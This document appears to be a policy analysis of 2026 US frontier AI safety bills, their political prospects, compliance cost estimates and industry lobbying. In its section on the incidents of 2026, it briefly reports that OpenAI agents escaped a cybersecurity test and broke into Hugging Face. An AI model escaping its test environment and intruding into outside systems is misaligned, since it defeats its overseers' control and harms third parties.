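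No other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give the government a new power and prevent some improvised uses of existing ones. The June 2026 export control directive on two Anthropic models might have been harder to issue under the bill, depending on the government's stated reasons.

The bill is stricter than California's law in two other ways. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt.

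The sponsors narrowed preemption to frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and their summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Preemption could also affect the California law on independent verification that LaCasse describes, which Governor Newsom signed shortly before September. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The summary gives no expiry date for preemption, although Roll Call was still reporting a three-year limit in September.

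These changes won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to the June draft but now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, calling the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date". ARI was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later action.

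Trahan's plans had grown by November. Her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that Trahan would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for legislation clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Such liability would be a significant addition to the FRONTIER Act, which relies on fines for breaking its rules.

The most powerful sponsors were in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on the draft. The draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge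 those decisions in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

As described, the proposal resembles California's vetoed SB 1047, with the important addition of a federal power to block releases. But the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. It is too early to conclude that Thune and Cruz were ready to vote for a strict law.

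A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley says the administration already does some of this informally and that the bill would add "a little more process". Another bill described in the article, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. California had dropped a similar requirement after the veto of SB 1047.

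In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further. Leaving out preemption of state laws answers the main objection of groups like ARI, but it gives up the provision that made federal rules attractive to industry. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praised the room the bill leaves for states, so it may still attract Republicans who dislike preemption.

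Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest bill. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
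|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte-Trahan) | Frameworks, audits and temporary emergency orders; overrides state frontier rules | In two House committees since July |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Duty of care; power to block releases; overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
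| Lieu-Moran bill | Kill switches; shutdown orders | Not enough support for a floor vote by September |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports and emergency power; states may go further | Outline published in November |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence; pause in development | Introduced in September |

The proposals disagree about which department should be in charge. Committees tend to defend the agencies they oversee, so a bill that gives the job to Commerce may get little support from members whose committees oversee Energy or Homeland Security.

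### How the incidents of 2026 changed the agenda

Anthropic's decision in the spring to restrict access to its Mythos model greatly increased White House concern about frontier AI, according to CSIS. The executive order on voluntary reviews followed in June, days before the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes an unusually active few weeks that also included the passage of the Illinois bill. Mythos probably made lawmakers more receptive, but it didn't inspire the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which Roll Call said had long been expected.

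The June order stayed voluntary partly for legal reasons. A president can tell federal agencies to offer safety reviews, but needs statutory authority to make private companies submit to them. This can't be the full explanation, because President Biden's 2023 order used a defence production law to make developers report on their largest models. Trump revoked that order and chose not to go as far in his own.

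A voluntary scheme also gave the White House wide discretion. It could offer reviews to companies that cooperated and still use export controls against a particular model, as it did on June 12. By September it had shared an outline of its review process with a handful of companies but had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the reviews required of companies. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued.

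In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident helped the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue for their bill, which they introduced the same week but had been revising since June. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Sen. Josh Hawley later announced plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions.

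The Senate talks followed a similar course. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report, the three senators nearly had a bill in July, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up. The company wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reported that Klobuchar nevertheless promised to advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess.

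In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the Senate bill was the only viable option before 2027. LaCasse relays an account that the resignation largely motivated the bill, but the July report makes that hard to accept. The resignation more likely revived a stalled negotiation.

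The revival was brief. New arguments over how far the bill should go arose within a day of the first report, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. By September 29, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

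Part of the problem was that Congress had only a few weeks of work left before the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. But a short calendar matters less when leaders agree on a bill and want it passed.

### What the leaders said in September

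Roll Call collected the leaders' positions on September 15. Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. He said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Most of the bills before Congress didn't include a moratorium, so his argument about China was stronger against Sanders than against Obernolte.

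Trump was more dismissive, calling the issue a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. That is partly right, as the export control directive showed, but those powers depend on how a president chooses to use them, and they don't oblige a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

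Thune said he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach, but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, didn't expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch.

Tillis disagreed with Trump that the issue is a hoax, but he wanted companies to first work out how to regulate themselves and penalise those that don't comply. Congress could then, in his view, put some of those rules into law. SB 53 came about in much the same way. Tillis is retiring, so he won't be in the next Senate to support such a bill.

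Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. She opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption of state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She wasn't part of Thune's negotiations at the time, although a bill would normally go through the committee on which she is the senior Democrat.

The leaders disagreed about both whether there was a problem and how to solve it. Even if Thune and Klobuchar had settled every detail of their bill, they would still have needed Johnson to schedule it and Trump to sign it.

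### What Democratic control changes in January 2027

Bills from the current Congress expire when the new one begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, so their chairs can hold hearings on AI bills that Republican chairs ignored, and their leaders can schedule votes. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, which should make weak federal rules with broad preemption much harder to pass.

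Democrats will also be able to compel testimony. Casar wants AI executives to appear under oath. House Democrats have considered a select committee on AI with subpoena power, though LaCasse notes that Democrats on the existing committees may not want to share their authority. Hearings can produce evidence even if no bill passes. In October, senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways their designers didn't intend, and from January they can require the companies to answer.

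Safety testing will compete with other AI issues for floor time. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to become majority leader, said one of his priorities is protecting consumers from higher electricity costs linked to data centres. A bill on those costs may also be easier to pass than one on safety testing. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that a relatively weak measure on electricity costs was the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

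Trump still has the veto after the election and will keep it until January 2029. Overriding it would take many Republican votes in both chambers. Ending debate in the Senate would also take Republican votes unless Democrats have 60 of their own. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and Reuters described the odds of any such legislation as steep.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, was more optimistic. He told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Events in 2026 make it doubtful that anything short of a disaster would build that support. The break-in at Hugging Face and a prominent researcher's resignation led to letters, briefings and new bills, but no vote on a safety mandate.

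Mills also suggested that Democrats could add AI rules to a bill that has to pass. Trump would have to accept the rules or veto a bill he needed. But Cruz tried to attach an AI provision to the 2025 budget bill, and lost it because it divided his own party. Preemption, which Trahan's bill includes, could divide Democrats in the same way because many of her colleagues oppose it.

A bill that Trump would sign is probably the more realistic route. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, defended the FRONTIER Act by saying Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". Such a bill would almost certainly have to preempt some state laws, given the White House's position in March. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

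Democrats can also wait, because if Congress passes nothing, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force and other states can pass more. Companies that want a single national standard won't get one from a stalemate, so they have more reason to accept stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption than they did when Republicans controlled Congress.

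## What compliance costs and who bears it

Trade groups have opposed nearly every frontier AI bill as too costly to comply with, but they rarely say how much compliance would cost. NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, warned of an "impossible compliance obligation" in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) but gave no figure.

To comply with a safety law, a developer may have to pay employees to write frameworks and reports, test models and answer auditors' questions, and pay the auditors' fees. It may have to repeat some of this work for each state. It may also have to release a model later than planned, pay a fine or defend a lawsuit. Staff and audit fees are the easiest costs to estimate, but delay and lawsuits could cost far more.

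### Staff and paperwork

The closest thing to an official US estimate of compliance costs comes from a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The rule would require companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, or own very large computing clusters, to report to the department every quarter. According to the Federal Register (2024), the department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced". The department based the rule on the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

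Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. Three trade groups told the department that its total was far too low. Official paperwork estimates are unreliable in general, but they can be too high as well as too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by federal auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

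Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, then asked three chatbots to estimate the hours compliance would take. For the Commerce Department's rule, their estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year. He concludes that official figures are probably too low, but two of the three estimates are close to the official 333.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an article opposing the RAISE Act, used the same method in June 2025, when the bill was still in committee and stricter than the final law. The chatbots' estimates range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These estimates are weak evidence, since nobody had yet complied with such a law. But even this opponent's highest figure comes to about $1.4 million at $500 an hour, or 0.28% of revenue for a company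 that takes in $500 million.

Some of the duties are very light. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of an earlier version of the bill, suggests that a company could disclose a safety incident in two sentences.

Cost estimates for other kinds of AI law are much larger. Rinehart's highest estimate for California's rules on automated decisions is $210 billion over ten years, but it assumes that all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law must comply and that they hire contractors at market rates. AEI (2025), again using chatbots to produce the estimate, puts the cost of another California bill on automated decisions at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. Neither figure applies to a law that covers a handful of frontier developers.

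### Testing and outside audits

The most detailed estimate of testing costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit published it during the final negotiations over the act and used it to argue for stricter rules. The estimate is based on the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under negotiation, rather than the law the EU eventually adopted.

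For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the study estimated that internal tests would cost about €362,500, assuming five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation added about €101,000, and documentation and quality management another €360,000, bringing the total to 1.34% of the estimated investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total rose to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion.

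The percentages somewhat understate the burden of compliance because the investment includes chips that the developer can use again. But even if the true cost of the largest model were a tenth of the investment, compliance would be only 0.7% of that cost. The estimate also depends on companies already having their own testing teams. A company without one would have to spend more.

Illinois-style audits would be an additional expense. The Future Society put outside evaluation of its largest model at about €410,000, but an auditor who examines a whole company has more to check. The price would also depend on how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, which differ in how much access the auditor gets and how much they take on trust. It recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers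 in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Besides the auditor's fee, a review takes up staff time. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews and lawyers oversee confidential documents. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, but some of this work is the same whatever the size of the review.

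Giving outside reviewers access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The theft of a frontier model could cost far more than any audit. But by May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had voluntarily promised to commission such reviews, so they apparently consider the risk manageable.

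Illinois may have made its audits more expensive by allowing penalties against auditors. CSIS warns that the penalties could discourage independent researchers from doing audits. With fewer auditors to choose from, developers would probably pay more.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Authors' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, December 2023 | European Parliament's draft AI Act | Salaries, interviews and costs in other industries | Wanted stricter rules | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
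| Federal Register, September 2024 | Proposed US reporting rule | Agency estimate with no breakdown | Proposed the rule | 5,000 hours a year for all companies |
| Rinehart, June 2025 | RAISE Act in committee | Chatbots' answers | Opposed the bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year |

No one appears to have published a sound estimate of what SB 1047, SB 53, Illinois SB 315 or the 2026 federal bills would cost developers. For SB 53, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists costs to the state, including an "unknown but potentially significant" amount for enforcing the whistleblower rules.

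### Delay and legal exposure

A short delay in releasing a model can cost a company more than all the compliance paperwork. Suppose a company with $12 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would raise its sales by 5%. Each month of delay would cost it $50 million in sales. The Future Society's calculation for its largest model includes 5.3 months of extra internal testing but counts only the salaries, about €644,000. Holding the model back for that long would lose the company about $265 million in sales. It could avoid most of this by testing during development, so the loss depends on how much of the testing has to wait until the model is finished.

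The objection that regulation causes delay applies mainly to licensing. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a bill that would require developers of high-risk systems to get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to regulation, worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved. He also noted that officials could use their discretion to favour insiders. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't make developers wait for permission, so they should cause little delay.

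Legal exposure varies just as much between bills, from SB 53's capped fines to the damages suits that SB 1047 would have allowed. To estimate the expected cost, a company would need to know its chance of losing a case and how much a court would award. No court has yet decided a case under a frontier AI law, so any estimate would be largely guesswork.

### Fixed costs and the advantage of size

Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer, large or small, $5 million a year. That is a fairly high figure for a transparency mandate with an audit. The cost of the hours in Rinehart's highest estimate, The Future Society's testing costs for one very large model and an assumed $1 million for an audit add up to roughly $3.5 million.

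| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

A company with $10 million in revenue probably couldn't survive a $5 million compliance cost, while one with $50 billion could recover it by raising prices 0.01%. This is why critics say that safety rules protect large incumbents. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, part of a campaign against the RAISE Act, says compliance burdens would give large companies an advantage.

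*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, that found technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% and production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. But the costs fell on small firms, and large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. The exemption also covers audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The campaign's charge is largely wrong about these laws, because the costs fall on incumbents rather than their small rivals.

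Under the revenue threshold, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full $5 million cost, and it has to start preparing before it gets there. The threshold also misses well-funded laboratories with few customers. A startup that spends $300 million on training but sells almost nothing escapes the main duties, even if its model is as dangerous as a competitor's.

The argument that regulation favours incumbents is more convincing against licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, acknowledges that companies with more products tend to get faster approvals and need less evidence. It suggests using applicants' fees to subsidise small and new firms.

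### Meeting several states' rules

If 50 states each passed a law that cost $5 million a year to comply with, and compliance work for one state never counted towards another, the total would be $250 million a year. That is about half the annual revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, but only 0.5% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion. State laws this incompatible would therefore give the largest developers a considerable advantage.

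The three frontier laws are nowhere near that. Law firms describe them in different ways. Davis Wright Tremaine stresses their "core regulatory template", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the documents are much the same but the details differ. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats as yet another state standard. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, which means hurrying some reports but not running two safety programmes.

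OpenAI has already prepared a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework, for California, New York and Illinois. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 and said the three states were creating "a de facto national framework". Earlier, Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* noted that a New York copy of California's SB 53 would be largely redundant for developers already covered in California. The main difference would be that New York's attorney general could punish them too.

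Audits are the biggest exception. A critic quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that the three states would use the same framework in the first year. If other states copy Illinois's audit requirement, one auditor could probably do most of the work for all of them, but the costs could multiply if each state writes its own.

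The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for broader AI laws. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* says that Colorado's governor wanted Congress to preempt laws like the one his own state had passed. The Colorado law covered companies that used AI in hiring or lending, many of which have no compliance team to track different states' rules.

### Critics of the bills and a reply

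Some of the best criticism of state AI safety bills comes from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025) objected to New York's original bill, and *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) objected to an early version of SB 1047. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) replied that these objections would count against "literally any law".

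Frazier's main objection was that the RAISE Act was vague. It would have required "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, but researchers don't agree on what those protections are. State judges with little training in AI would have to decide, and later courts might follow their mistakes. Ball and Rozenshtein asked whether OpenAI would have "caused" any resulting damage if a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant. They added that there might have been no cars if the first carmakers had been held to reasonable safety standards without guidance.

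Salib answers that all laws contain some vague terms, and that flexible terms are useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions. Such terms let companies choose the safeguards that interfere least with their work. SB 1047's sponsors also narrowed its wording on causation, for instance by excluding harms based on information already available online.

Salib is right that vagueness is a poor reason to reject a whole bill, since courts already apply "reasonable care" to doctors and drivers. But those courts can rely on many earlier cases. The first AI developers to be sued would have to pay for the litigation that settles what "reasonable care" means for AI, so they might reasonably prefer a specific rule, even a strict one.

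The critics also doubted that states could enforce these laws. Ball and Rozenshtein noted that California had a $60 billion deficit, could offer only government salaries and had no access to classified intelligence. Frazier feared that a short-staffed attorney general would pursue the smallest labs because they had the weakest lawyers. Salib replied that every regulator has limited resources, and that very few startups could afford the $100 million in training costs that would bring them under the bill. The doubt about enforcement is in tension with the complaint about cost, because a company that expects no enforcement can spend little or nothing on compliance. The burden would then fall on the companies that obey the law anyway.

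The shortage of auditors is a more practical problem. NetChoice argued that Illinois was requiring audits when there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for them. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who qualified. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, agree that the field needs accreditation and many more auditors. They say the two most demanding levels of audit are not yet feasible. But checking whether a company followed its own framework is easier than judging whether a model is safe. Homewood and colleagues suggest accounting firms, law firms and AI evaluation groups as possible reviewers.

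Salib's reply is weakest for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall the weights or control what others do with them. Ball and Rozenshtein argue that few companies would publish weights if they could later be liable for the results, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, made the same argument against the RAISE Act. This objection wouldn't apply to most laws, including most AI laws. Salib treats it mainly as a question of burdens on small companies, but exempting startups doesn't help a large developer that wants to publish its weights.

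Whether discouraging a model's release is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is. If it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, discouraging its release would be the purpose of the law. For a less dangerous model, the public would lose a useful research tool for little gain in safety. Existing state laws mostly avoid this problem because they don't ban risky releases.

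Salib also argued that rejecting the RAISE Act would probably lead to a worse law or none at all, because Congress was not going to offer a better one soon. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same point in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*: "the optimal version is one that exists". New York kept the duty to publish a framework but dropped the vague duty to be safe. This addressed Frazier's complaint about vagueness but also removed the bill's strongest protection.

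### How much of the resistance cost explains

Staff, testing and audits cost the largest developers too little to explain much of their opposition. The laws also add less than the $5 million in the example, because these companies already do much of what the laws require. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. If a developer already spends $4 million a year on this work, the law adds only $1 million.

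The companies' behaviour also suggests that these costs matter little to them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois law, even though its audits make it more expensive to comply with than SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce lobbying effort against the Illinois bill by the industry other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the businesses that trade groups represent are too small for the law to cover, so they may worry more about what legislators will require next.

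Sources told Transformer that New York Governor Hochul's proposed changes to the RAISE Act went further than the state's tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for. The lobby preferred some of the act's language to California's. If the sources are right, local companies' compliance costs can't fully explain why she weakened the bill.

Delay and legal exposure explain more of the industry's opposition than paperwork does. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have subjected developers to much more of both than the laws that followed. A company could rationally support a law that costs it $5 million a year and fight one that might cost it $265 million in lost sales. A sponsor trying to reduce industry opposition would therefore probably gain more by limiting delays and capping penalties than by cutting paperwork, although those limits would make the law easier to ignore.

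## Who organises against binding rules and how much they spend

A safety mandate puts most of its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits across the whole population. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later used a similar distinction to explain which regulations pass.

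Suppose a mandate would cost five developers $100 million a year in total and prevent $1 billion a year in damage among 330 million people. The country would be $900 million a year better off. But each developer would lose $20 million, easily enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while each person would gain about $3, hardly enough to justify writing to a senator. If the developers spent a tenth of their expected loss, $10 million, on fighting the mandate, 3.3 million people would have to give up their entire $3 to match it.

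People can also leave the work to others, since a law protects them whether or not they helped to pass it. Five companies face the same temptation, but they can easily see which of them isn't paying. The public's disadvantage is probably worse for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows which disaster a law prevented or who would have died in it.

In what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, a law with concentrated costs and scattered benefits can still pass if someone takes up the public's cause, often after a scandal or an accident. Scott Wiener took up that cause in California, and Alex Bores did in New York. Olson allowed for another exception, in which one member of a group cares enough to pay for everybody. Anthropic and a few wealthy donors do something like this in AI politics, so supporters of safety rules have more money than the simple theory predicts.

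### The coalition against mandates

Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for preemption, usually to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A company that wants preemption might still accept a federal law that requires audits. But the 2025 moratorium, the version of preemption that came closest to passing, would not have replaced the state laws with anything.

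Venture investors are at least as active as the developers. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm, hired 42 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, almost as many as Google. A venture fund makes most of its profit from the few startups that become enormous, so a law that exempts small companies still threatens its most important investments.

Trade associations led the opposition to California's SB 53. They let companies oppose a bill without signing their own names. They also represent businesses that no frontier AI law covers but that may worry a later law will.

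Open-source advocates object that developers can't control a model once its weights are public. They have much less money than the companies, but they make it harder to portray opposition to a bill as purely a defence of large companies.

The White House opposes strict rules mainly because it thinks they would slow American companies and help China. Industry leaders also have unusual access to the White House. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Oracle's chairman and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports that David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy in 2025, and his firm held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Sacks would profit from light regulation,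 though he may also sincerely believe it is best for the country.

Most congressional Republicans side with the White House. The exceptions, such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were enough to defeat the 2025 moratorium. Issue One reports that conservative think tanks and commentators, including Steve Bannon, have also criticised the administration for letting technology billionaires curry favour.

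### The coalition for mandates

The groups that want binding rules have less in common. Safety groups such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation worry about catastrophes. Unions worry about jobs, child-safety groups about chatbots and social media, and consumer groups about fraud, discrimination and prices. Some conservatives distrust large technology companies or want to protect families and state powers.

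These groups can easily unite against preemption because it threatens state laws that each of them values, but they have less reason to unite behind a mandate for frontier models. A child-safety group, for example, might accept preemption in return for a strong children's law, which is close to the bargain Blackburn wanted in 2025. That may be why the coalition has been much better at saving state laws than at passing a federal law.

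Fortune (2026) reported in late June that political committees favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million for those favouring lighter regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made a claim that isn't true of the elections when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

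Much of the safety side's money comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. Anthropic says transparency is the first step towards letting policymakers and the public see how companies develop AI, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. It also has a commercial motive, because a law requiring its existing practices costs it little and binds its competitors. The two motives are compatible, but the cases where they diverge matter most to supporters of stricter rules. In the 2026 Senate talks, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models, so it doesn't support every mandate.

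### Companies that changed position

OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported the Illinois audit law in 2026. Axios suggests a cynical explanation for the industry's grander proposals: companies can make them knowing they won't be adopted, and later say they warned Washington. This could explain OpenAI's call for licensing, which no legislature was close to adopting, but not its support for the Illinois bill, which passed.

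OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has used his family's money, not the company's, to help fund a campaign against stricter rules. A legislator who receives OpenAI's letter of support for an audit bill may still reasonably wonder whether the letter or the campaign funding better reflects the company's position.

Meta has set up its own political operation. Issue One reports that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Some of Meta's money goes to state politics, and state legislatures have been passing AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas. Meta also has data centres there, so safety rules may not have been its main concern.

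### What the lobbying records show

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. They don't have to break the spending down by subject or say which side they took.

In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on at least one of these issues in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Several clients often hire the same lobbyist, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a client and a lobbyist. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. The rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

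The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). All of the top 30 clients were companies or corporate trade groups, which is the imbalance that Olson's theory predicts. But some of these lobbyists may not have been fighting safety mandates. The list also includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, and a hospital lobbyist who mentions AI may only want Medicare to pay for a diagnostic tool. Tanglis and O'Grady go too far when they conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, because a count of lobbyists can't establish what would have passed without them.

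The spending figures have a similar limitation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. Issue One found that eight large technology companies spent a total of $71 million on lobbying that year, on all subjects. That total excludes Anthropic, whose spending is reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

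| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

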